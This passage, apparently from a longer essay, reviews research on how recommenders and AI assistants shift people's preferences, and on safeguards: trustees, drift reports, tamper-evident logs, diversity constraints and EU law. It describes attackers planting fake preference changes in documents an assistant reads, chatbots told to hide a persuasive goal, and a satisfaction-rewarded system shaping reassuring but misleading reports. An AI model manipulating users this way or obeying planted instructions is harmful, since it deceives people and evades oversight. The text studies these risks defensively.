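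In interviews and surveys in three European countries, patients and professionals had few worries that a directive might be invalid because the past and present selves were different people. This is somewhat reassuring about psychiatric directives, where an illness separates the two selves, but it provides little evidence about a commitment that binds someone for 30 years.

### Ranking by what people say they want

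A recommender can ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers, which gives more weight to their considered judgement without binding them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how much such a ranking would differ from one based on engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

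Compared with the recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.17). Overall, they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

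The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then chose the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, partisan and hostile.

However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who say what they want can therefore end up seeing fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in how the feed broke ties, which were common because tweets could get only three possible scores. The first version broke ties at random. Favouring less hostile tweets instead left far less hostile content in the feed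 without showing people more of their own side.

Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side deliberately, but their own race or religion more by reflex.

The feed rearranged about 20 tweets, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked, and nobody used it. A real platform could choose from far more posts, including civil ones from opponents. The experiment shows that what people click on differs from what they say they want, but it can't show whether a feed based on stated wishes would change people less over time. The answers also came from people's present selves, whose tastes a feed may already have changed. To give someone's earlier self a say, a platform would have to keep her old answers and continue using them to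 choose posts.

People who get direct control over a feed can narrow it too. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave half of 102 users sliders to see and change the political and topical interests a news recommender had inferred. The other half could only vote articles up or down. Both groups steered towards less politically diverse news. Users with sliders were more likely than the others to move to milder articles if they had started with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to move to extreme articles if they had started with mild ones.

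Asking about values in general may not work any better. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that lets people re-rank their feeds by values, and reports that users often chose to see more of values such as knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which describes feeds ranked by people's survey answers about their values, cautions that the values people hold may differ from what they want to see; someone who values humility, for example, may not want to read about it every day.

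### Feeds that follow written instructions

Language models now let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the user's request to the usual ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Asking a language model to check every item against every request would cost too much, so the researchers used one to judge 220,000 simulated cases and trained a much cheaper model to imitate its judgments. A request can apply once or permanently, as in "Never recommend me war movies". A permanent request is a mild form of precommitment, because it still applies when the user would have clicked on a war film.

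Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On seven-point scales, written requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. They liked a similar share of the films under both systems. The participants were film enthusiasts, the study lasted half an hour, and w was set so high that the request almost completely determined the ranking. On a live platform, the company would normally choose w, and if it chose a low value, the user's request would barely affect the ranking.

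In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), 15 users of the social network Bluesky built feeds from written prompts and used them over several weeks. The feeds helped participants find new content and filter out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, but took more effort than they were used to.

People also struggle to describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they might have missed, while the rest revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed based on the interview and 29 per cent preferred their original feed. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly between their revised and original feeds.

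The interview influenced participants' wishes as well as uncovering them. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them, and Popowski and colleagues conclude that suggestions "actively shape preference formation". If Ruth's system helped her write down her wishes, it could influence the document meant to restrain it, so someone independent of the system should conduct her interview.

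Large platforms have adopted written controls quickly. Instagram extended its controls to the main feed in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*), and Facebook launched written prompts that October (MediaPost, 2026, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*). *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Meta uses on both platforms. It turns a person's activity into a plain-language list of interests, which she can read and edit. Her edits take precedence over anything the system infers later, until she changes them.

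In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it.

Edits also measurably change what people are shown. On the day people added interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for 79.6 per cent of those interests on average. In a randomized test, switching off the features that promote added interests reduced a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. People liked 11.55 per cent of the recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90 per cent of the others, but they spent 10 per cent less time on each matching one. A company that judged the feature by viewing time alone would therefore have a reason to weaken it.

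CLEAR comes closer than the other systems to giving an earlier self a lasting say, because a user's instruction stays in effect even when her later behaviour contradicts it. But she can delete the instruction whenever she likes, so it restrains only the recommender. Meta has not reported whether people who write instructions drift less than those who don't.

### When guarding a profile blocks real change

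A record of someone's wishes is of little use if someone else can rewrite it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies AI assistants that keep a long-term record of a user's preferences. Suppose the record shows that an engineer likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later the assistant reads a sentence saying she now wants short summaries with no code. She may have become a manager, she may want brevity only in certain meetings, or she may have been sarcastic. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document the assistant read for her.

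The researchers built a benchmark of simulated conversations to test whether assistants can tell these cases apart. The results below come from 480 conversations with 96 simulated users.

| How the assistant updates its record | Genuine changes it followed | Planted changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Replaces an old preference with any new one that contradicts it | 81.5% | 34.8% |
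| Accepts only what arrives directly from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

Filtering statements by their source blocked most attacks, but the assistant then missed about a quarter of the user's real changes of mind. An assistant that kept the entire history without a filter still followed only 73.4 per cent of those changes, so the filter did not cause all of the misses.

CAPTURE, the researchers' own system, checks the conversation history as well as the source. It can accept a new preference, limit it to one setting, or quarantine it. A quarantined preference has no effect on replies and lapses after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it. When the system is too uncertain, it asks the user, at most about once in every 12 interactions. An attacker who knew how CAPTURE worked raised the success rate of planted changes to 24.7 per cent, close to the 22.1 per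 cent for the simple source check under the same kind of attack.

Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that looks only at where a statement came from and how long ago the assistant last confirmed the old preference. Against the best possible attacker,

share of planted changes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how different the two kinds of change look by those two features. If δ is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10 per cent of genuine changes must accept at least 70 per cent of planted ones. Asking the user can beat this limit because it brings in new information.

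Ruth's problem is harder because the influence comes from the system itself. The benchmark's nearest equivalent is a user innocently pasting a passage written by an attacker into the conversation. The source check let through 43.6 per cent of planted changes in that case, compared with 17.5 per cent for CAPTURE. If Ruth's system has made her lose interest in cabinetmaking, she will say so sincerely, in her own words, and confirm it if asked, so even a perfect check on who made the statement can't reveal why she came to believe it.

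### Bringing in someone else

The nobleman relied on his wife as well as his document, and Ruth could likewise name trustees. A trustee has a say in whether Ruth's recorded wishes may change, whereas an approver's ratings become the system's reward.

The law offers two broad models, guardianship and supported decision-making. Under guardianship, a court gives one person the power to decide for another whom it considers unable to decide alone. Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the person and gives her help, such as in understanding her options or explaining what she wants. The United Nations committee on the rights of persons with disabilities strongly favours supported decision-making. Gergel and colleagues report that the committee rejects the notion of impaired decision-making capacity altogether and has called for an end to involuntary treatment. In their survey, however,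 most respondents wanted other people to be able to overrule them in some circumstances.

A French trial provides some of the best evidence on helping people write advance directives. According to its protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorders*, researchers planned to recruit 400 people who had been compulsorily admitted to hospital within the past year. Half were to get help writing a directive from a trained peer support worker, who would also invite them to name a trusted person as their healthcare agent and to share the document with that person and their psychiatrist. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reported significantly fewer compulsory admissions in the group with directives. The trial tested these forms of help together,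 so the result doesn't show how much the trusted person contributed.

Parents are the most familiar overseers of other people's feeds. Supervision tools typically let them see how long a child spends on an app, set limits or restrict content. Companies are adding options, and DiResta and Kramer (2026) mention in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state. But no published trial appears to show whether parental supervision affects what a child comes to want. Parental supervision is also a poor model for Ruth, because parents expect to hand over control as the child matures, while Ruth's trustees would be protecting her younger self's judgement against her older self.

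Friends and communities can play a lighter role. El Malki and colleagues review several such tools:

- NUGU lets groups of people set shared goals for cutting down their smartphone use and check on one another.
- Cura learns from a community's votes which posts its chosen curators would endorse, and builds a feed from them. In tests it halved antisocial behaviour without extra work for moderators.
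- MyTime involves no one else, but lets people set limits in advance on apps they consider a poor use of time. It reduced use of those apps by 21 per cent and left use of others unchanged.

Bluesky users can also subscribe to feeds that other people have designed, some of which have tens of thousands of users, according to Popowski and colleagues. These tools change what people see or how long they spend looking. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether any of them reduces preference drift. A community's preferences can also drift along with those of its members.

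### Terms for Ruth's world

Ruth's earlier self can restrict the system instead of restricting Ruth. An assistant that refuses to order Alice's burger restricts Alice, whereas a rule that forbids it to soothe her health worries to get better ratings restricts only the assistant. Similarly, Ruth can record a rule that the system must never make her workshop more frustrating to turn her away from it. At 60 she would still be free to watch television all day, so her older self would have much less to complain about than the nobleman. Such rules don't prevent slow drift that occurs as a side effect, however, so she may also want to record wishes about how her life should go.

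These two kinds of wish need different degrees of protection. The periods in the table are illustrative, and no study has tested them.

| What Ruth records | Who can change it | Waiting period | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods the system may never use | Ruth, with two of three trustees | Six months | Never, but trustees review it every five years |
| How the system should divide her day | Ruth alone | One month | After five years, unless she renews it |
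| Her right to leave and to meet people outside | Ruth can extend it alone, but needs all three trustees to reduce it | One year | Never |

Most changes in preference would not need anyone's consent. If Ruth had to consult a trustee before giving up cabinetmaking for painting, she would be worse off than people are now, since they can drop a hobby without asking anyone. Trustees are needed mainly for changes that would make later drift harder to notice or reverse.

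A binding that never lapses eventually leaves a person governed by an earlier self they no longer resemble, but the system can easily get around one that lapses quickly by waiting. CAPTURE has an automatic rule that quickly reduces the weight of old preferences. Even in the layer of its record meant for stable preferences, an unconfirmed preference loses about 1 per cent of its remaining weight each day, leaving less than 3 per cent after a year. This may suit an assistant that tracks what kind of explanations an engineer likes, but it would be useless for wishes meant to last for decades.

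Renewal can still let a person's wishes drift a long way through a series of modest changes. Suppose Ruth begins by telling the system to plan for four hours of craft a day, and cuts this by a quarter at each five-year renewal. After 30 years, the plan would include only 43 minutes a day. At each renewal, she and her trustees should therefore see her first set of wishes beside the latest.

A waiting period gives a passing mood time to fade. OneSec, another tool in El Malki and colleagues' review, does this briefly by making people pause and breathe before an app opens. But drift does not fade in a month, and during that time the system could strengthen the wish it had caused. The system should therefore hold the relevant settings fixed while Ruth waits. For the most serious changes, she should spend part of the wait outside the system, though a few weeks away may not undo years of influence.

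Choosing the trustees may be the hardest part. If each of three trustees has a 20 per cent chance of missing a harmful change, and they err independently, a majority will miss it only about 10 per cent of the time. If the same influence misleads all three, so that they always err together, a majority will miss it 20 per cent of the time. Trustees who live in personal worlds run by the same company could easily share Ruth's drift. They might see nothing odd in six hours of entertainment a day, because they have come to want the same thing.

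Rotation makes it harder for the system to win over a particular trustee, but a newcomer knows only what Ruth is like today. Someone who has known her for 30 years can remember how she used to talk about her work, but may have grown used to each small change. A mixed panel could include one old friend and two outsiders who serve for a few years each. An independent body should appoint the outsiders, because Ruth would tend to nominate people she likes and the system influences whom she meets. The body should also confirm in person that each trustee is a real person, since a system that can simulate Ruth's sister could fake the sister's consent. Old friends die, and over a lifetime most of the panel will be people the young Ruth never met.

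Trustees can also abuse their position. An heir or an employee of the company may have reasons to keep Ruth's preferences as they are, and even an honest trustee may mistake a change he dislikes for one the system caused. Trustees should therefore only be able to refuse or delay changes to the safeguards, not tell Ruth how to live.

The delay must also have a limit. If Ruth, now 70, asks three times over two years to drop one of her early rules, and does so outside her world and with independent advice, the trustees should agree. The exception is her right to leave, which is almost no burden to keep. This rule would not protect Ruth if the system had changed her permanently and she had no regrets, but without it, the wishes she had at 30 could overrule her for the rest of her life.

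## Telling people how the system is influencing them

Ruth can renew her early wishes, and her trustees can refuse changes to her safeguards, but they can use these powers well only if they know what the system has done and how much she has changed. Companies and lawmakers use "transparency" to mean at least four kinds of information, shown here with examples from Ruth's world.

| Information | What Ruth might read | What it leaves out |
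|---|---|---|
| Why the system offered an item | "You finished the last series of this quiz show" | Whether she liked quiz shows before she entered |
| The profile the system holds | "Strong interest in quiz shows, weak interest in cabinetmaking" | What the profile contained two years ago |
| What the system is optimized for | "The system aims to raise your evening report" | Whether it has raised her reports by changing her |
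| How she has changed since an earlier date | "You used to prefer the workshop to a good programme, and now you prefer the programme" | Why she changed |

People can see that their preferences have drifted only if they are shown how those preferences compare with the ones they had at an earlier date. If a system tells Ruth it is recommending a quiz show because she enjoys them, that explanation is accurate however she came to enjoy them. The lists of interests that Meta lets people read and edit also describe only the present. A statement of the system's objective can reveal an incentive to influence people, but not drift that occurs as a side effect.

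### A drift report for Ruth

A drift report would show Ruth's past and present answers to the same fixed questions side by side, along with the changes the system made to her surroundings. The figures below are invented.

| | On entry | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day of craft, company and entertainment | 4, 3 and 3 | 2, 2 and 6 |
| Share of an imagined free afternoon she would spend in a workshop where one joint in 20 splits | 75% | 30% |
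| Average answer to that question in worlds with fixed settings | 75% | 60% |
| Joints that split in her own workshop | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Average evening report, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The last two rows matter most when Ruth reads them together, because her reports rose while her workshop became more frustrating. The report should also include a few sentences she wrote or recorded on entry about why she loved the craft, because a percentage may mean little to her if she no longer remembers caring.

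The report can't prove what caused Ruth to lose interest in her craft, but it can include the probability that adaptation did. Suppose that in a randomized trial, 40 in every 100 occupants of adaptive worlds lose as much interest in their craft as she did, compared with 10 in every 100 in worlds with fixed settings. At most 10 of the 40 would have lost interest anyway, so adaptation caused the loss for at least 30. Unless something sets Ruth apart from the others, the chance that it caused hers is at least three in four.

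### Tailored advice that people noticed

Telling people how a system is influencing them doesn't necessarily weaken its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American adults with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence supported any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI model, GPT-5.4, for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought.

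The experiment had four versions, with 60 people in each. In two of them, the AI matched its writing style to the participant's personality. In two, it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances, such as their job, income, household and values. One version did both and one did neither. Each tailored reply had to mention at least one fact about the person's life. The financial evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in all four versions.

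Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 per cent (42 of 120) to 59.2 per cent (71 of 120). It also moved their rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the AI's style to their personality had no statistically significant effect once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

People noticed when the AI tailored its arguments to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the advice drew on their own situation at 5.57 with tailoring and 3.39 without it. They rated how much the AI had influenced them at 5.20 with tailoring and 4.46 without it. But tailoring made no detectable difference to how much they trusted or liked the AI, or to how correct they thought it was, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect.

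Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognize influence without resisting it. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because they did not randomly assign participants to be aware or unaware of the tailoring. Those who noticed it may have changed their rankings less than they would have otherwise. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the researchers measured them right after one conversation. When participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, tailoring produced no detectable extra shift towards the AI's choices.

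### What labels and warnings change

The simplest disclosure tells people they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure chatbot users know this. Such a label seems to do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and their effect did not differ significantly between readers who believed an AI had written them and readers who believed a human expert had.

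Disclosing the AI's purpose worked much better than only labeling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. The shift was only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

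People learned almost nothing new from the plain label, since at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions gave them information they couldn't see for themselves. Disclosing the instructions also made people more willing to support penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot, so disclosure may discourage manipulation even when some of the persuasive effect remains.

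A warning about promoted products had a much less certain effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one book from a catalogue, a fifth of which had been randomly marked as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Adding a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels lowered the chatbot's figure to 55.5 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published error estimates, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1.

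The two results may differ because a shopper who learns that a company is promoting a novel can still want to read it, whereas someone weighing a policy has reason to wonder what the other side would have said. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that their disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it, and Ruth would see hers every day for years.

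A more basic limit is that disclosing intent doesn't reveal unintended drift. If a system changes Ruth's preferences simply by choosing programmes she likes, it has no instruction to persuade her, and so none to disclose. She would learn of the change only from a drift report.

Explanations can even make people rely on an AI too much. In earlier research that Rahman and colleagues review, people relied more on an AI's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were correct or not. Interfaces that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective ones least. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing people an unpersonalized argument beside the personalized one, and letting them remove the personal facts it uses. Ruth, for example, could see what a simulated friend would have said without access to her profile.

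### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose some of this information. Article 27 of the text published by the Council of the EU requires them to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly from the section being ranked.

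Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). A chronological feed is the usual example.

These duties fall well short of a drift report. Article 27 requires a general account of how a recommender ranks content, which doesn't have to include an individual's profile or how it has changed. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) describes an earlier draft that would also have required platforms to disclose "the objective of the optimisation", but the adopted article does not list this among the required parameters. Regulators have stronger powers than users, because Article 40 lets them order a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders.

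In the best-known case about these two articles, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam found that Meta had breached both articles (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It ordered the company to keep a user's choice in place when she reopens the app and to make the option easy to find. Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 per cent of users would not see them until mid-March.

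In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders protect only Dutch users, and by July 2026 the European Commission had not issued its own guidance on how platforms should design these controls.

According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, Bits of Freedom had also asked the court to make Meta mark profiled sections as "Profiled" and publish the relative importance of its ranking parameters. The court ordered neither. Dutch users therefore gained a better way to opt out of the profiled feed, but no new information about how it worked.

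The Commission's own case against TikTok is closer to the subject of drift but relies on different articles. In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. These duties cover the effects of repeated recommendations on people, whereas Article 27 covers how a platform describes its ranking. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that this was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, which had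 so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

### How many people use the controls

No published data appear to show how many Europeans have switched to a feed without profiling. The European Commission didn't seem to know either. According to Fabbri, it invited bids in August 2025 for research into questions including how often users switch.

The limited evidence on how many people will use optional alternatives and tools is mixed. Among Americans who joined the 2023 feed experiment on X, about a quarter were already using the chronological feed, which suggests that a substantial minority will use a prominent alternative. However, they were paid volunteers and may have been unusually interested in their feeds. Far fewer people can end up using tools that they have to find and turn on. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, found that Meta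 had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use its opt-in break reminders.

A break reminder differs from a new feed, and teenagers may be less inclined than adults to restrain themselves. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an occupant will open a drift report just because one exists. The assessor could go through the main figures with Ruth at each interview and keep the full report available for anyone who wants it.

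### Why disclosure matters even when influence continues

The evidence gives designers little reason to count disclosure as protection against influence. But several other safeguards depend on it.

To endorse a changed preference on reflection, a person must know how it changed. The book experiment tested this on a small scale. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the groups whose chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 35 per cent. This drop equals about one in seven of those who had first kept it. The rest still kept their book after learning that someone had tried to influence their choice.

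They were judging a book they had chosen minutes earlier, and their other tastes had not changed. After ten years, Ruth would be judging the loss of her craft with the preferences that replaced it, so her approval would be weaker evidence. This is a reason to give her the first report within months, while she still clearly remembers what cabinetmaking meant to her. The changes will be small at that stage, so every later report should still include a comparison with her entry as well as with the previous report.

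Disclosure also makes outside checks possible. An auditor can object to a change in Ruth's workshop settings even if she doesn't understand it. KGI reports that internal documents from American lawsuits show Meta and TikTok tracking in detail how their products may affect minors, including compulsive use and late-night activity. But the companies' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act largely omitted this information.

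The third benefit is that a report can help people decide whether to leave a system. They can leave without one, but they may not see a reason to. If Ruth learns that her interest in the workshop has fallen three times as far as the average fall in worlds with fixed settings, she can ask for fixed settings, try a month outside the system or decide that she is happy as she is. The report would not make her any freer if it informed her without offering these choices.

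Companies could also use disclosure as an excuse, by arguing that an occupant who read her report and stayed has accepted everything in it. A designer can prevent this by setting limits on the system that apply regardless of what she has read. If the system may not secretly make her workshop more frustrating, a line about split joints on page four of her report should not make that acceptable.

### When the system writes the report

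In a personal world, the system would hold nearly all the information about Ruth and could control how she receives it. If its reward is her evening report, a drift report that upsets her will lower that reward. The system would have an incentive to make the drift report reassuring, and it could do so without saying anything false.

The system could choose comparison dates that make its influence look small. If Ruth's entertainment time rises by a minute every four days, a report that compared it with the previous month would show an increase of seven or eight minutes, and 24 such reports in a row could each look harmless. The system could also choose flattering measures, such as how much her remaining cabinets have improved, or say that she has "moved on" when she has lost interest. It could deliver the report after a particularly good evening, or have a simulated friend mention how well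 she looks.

Ruth would be unlikely to notice the system's influence on her. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide that they were promoting books, the chatbots became less persuasive, but 40.7 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book. Only 14.6 per cent of that group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Participants were choosing one book from a catalogue they could browse, while Ruth would have no independent view of her world.

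The independent assessor should therefore write the report, with the comparison dates fixed in advance, and give it to Ruth outside her world. The system should not see the report or talk to her about it until she has had time to respond. Even an honest report could influence her, since reading that she once loved cabinetmaking may make her feel she ought to still love it. The assessor should use the same neutral wording for every occupant and present changes in either direction in the same way.

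### What independent logs would add

An assessor can interview Ruth to find out how her answers have changed, but must rely on the company's account of what the system did in the meantime. A separate recorder could log every change to her world's settings, the programmes offered each evening, what simulated friends told her, and each new version of the system and its objective. It should record these at the point where they reach Ruth, because the system's own account of its decisions could be wrong or incomplete.

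The log would help distinguish the three ways Ruth might have come to want less cabinetmaking. If the system put her off the workshop, the log would show joints splitting more often before her interest fell. If better programmes drew her away, the workshop's settings would stay the same while her evening programmes improved. If she tired of joinery on her own, her answers to the assessor would probably change before the system altered much. The order of events wouldn't prove the cause, since the system might react to early signs of boredom that the assessor had missed. But a rising rate of split joints would at least give the assessor something specific to ask the company about.

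Nobody should be able to rewrite the log afterwards. One standard technique is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A trustee who keeps a copy of the latest code each week can detect any attempt to replace the whole log.

Auditors also have to read the log. At 600 decisions a day, it would grow by about 219,000 a year, so they would need software to find unusual patterns. The Digital Services Act offers a partial model for choosing auditors. It requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and Article 37 bars auditors whose fees depend on the result or who have audited the same company for more than ten years in a row.

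A complete log would also be a very intimate record of Ruth's life. The recorder could let auditors see the settings freely but encrypt her conversations, releasing extracts only with her consent or under rules she accepted before she entered. Those rules should let auditors read what her simulated friends say about how she lives. Otherwise, the system could shift its influence from the settings to conversations that nobody reads.

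A log of what reached Ruth would still leave out the options the system decided against. If the system considered introducing her to a boatbuilder but chose a quiz show instead, she would have no way of knowing. The recorder should therefore also store the main alternatives that the system considered and rejected, although it can't record possibilities the system never considered.

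## Keeping a wide range of experience available

Diversity constraints require a system to keep offering a range of things, including some that it predicts the person will like less than its first choice. They are meant to interrupt a feedback loop in which people become more interested in what they see and the system then shows them more of it. They act earlier than logging, which records the options a system rejects but doesn't give Ruth a chance to meet the boatbuilder.

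### The loop between exposure and interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop with a rule for how interests change. A person has an interest score, μ, for each kind of content. When a service shows her an item of that kind, she clicks with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−μ)), so a score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance. A click raises the score by a small amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

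Suppose the amount is 0.01, and a viewer starts with a 55 per cent chance of watching a cookery programme (μ = 0.2) and a 45 per cent chance of watching a history programme (μ = −0.2). One service offers her cookery every evening, while another alternates between the two. Leaving luck aside, the rule gives these results:

| Chance of watching | At the start | Always cookery, 500 evenings | Alternating, 500 evenings | Alternating, 1,000 evenings |
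|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 55% | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| History | 45% | 45% | 33% | 11% |

The alternating service slows the growth of her interest in cookery. But she ignores history programmes slightly more often than she watches them, so on average each one makes her like history a little less. After 1,000 evenings of equal exposure, her interest in history has nearly disappeared. The narrower service left that interest unchanged, but gave her no chance to act on it. Under the mere-exposure rule, the same history programmes would have increased her interest. Whether variety protects an interest therefore depends on how people react to content they are offered but ignore, which probably varies by type of content.

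Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in anything a service keeps showing forever becomes extreme, either positive or negative. If the catalogue stays the same, random recommendations therefore slow the drift but do not stop it. In a simulation with 100 items, a random recommender caused the slowest drift of the five tested, while the other four were soon recommending only about five items each. Adding a little randomness to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests made the drift faster, because it turned up items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

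The best remedy in the simulation was to keep adding new items while continuing to explore at random, so that the service never had to repeat items endlessly. Recommenders that always picked whatever already scored highest kept drifting even when new items were added. The model does not include boredom, which probably makes its drift more extreme than real people's.

Comparing people at a single moment can hide a narrowing of their habits over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using records from Amazon and Last.fm, and varied how often users followed recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. By the end, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied habits. But at any fixed rate, each user's variety fell over time with every recommender tested. A company that compared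 frequent and infrequent followers of its recommendations on one day might therefore conclude that it was broadening people's tastes while everyone's range was shrinking. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers modelled independent choice, since 40 per cent of the items that simulated users considered on their own were ones they had already bought or played most.

### Five ways to require variety

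In the table, qᵢ is the share of category i in what the system shows, vᵢ its share in what the person chooses, and pᵢ its share in her past choices. The designer sets the limits ℓᵢ, uᵢ and c, the weight λ and the probability ε.

| Constraint | Rule | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | ℓᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every category | Access to every category on the list |
| Entropy floor | −Σ vᵢ log vᵢ ≥ c | A fairly even spread, whichever categories supply it |
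| Calibration | Keep Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) small | Past interests, in proportion |
| Re-ranking for dissimilarity | Next item = highest (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the closest item already picked | Contrast within one list |
| Random exploration | With probability ε, show an item drawn at random | A small chance of seeing anything in the catalogue |

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, explain why a minimum share is needed. A system that learns from clicks keeps moving probability towards the category with the highest expected reward, until it shows nothing else. In their example, neither Republican nor Democratic articles may exceed 75 per cent of anyone's feed, so a Republican gets at least 25 per cent from the other side. The system can still choose the Democratic articles that suit her best. In tests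 on recorded and synthetic data, keeping the difference between two kinds of user below 60 percentage points reduced revenue by roughly 8 per cent.

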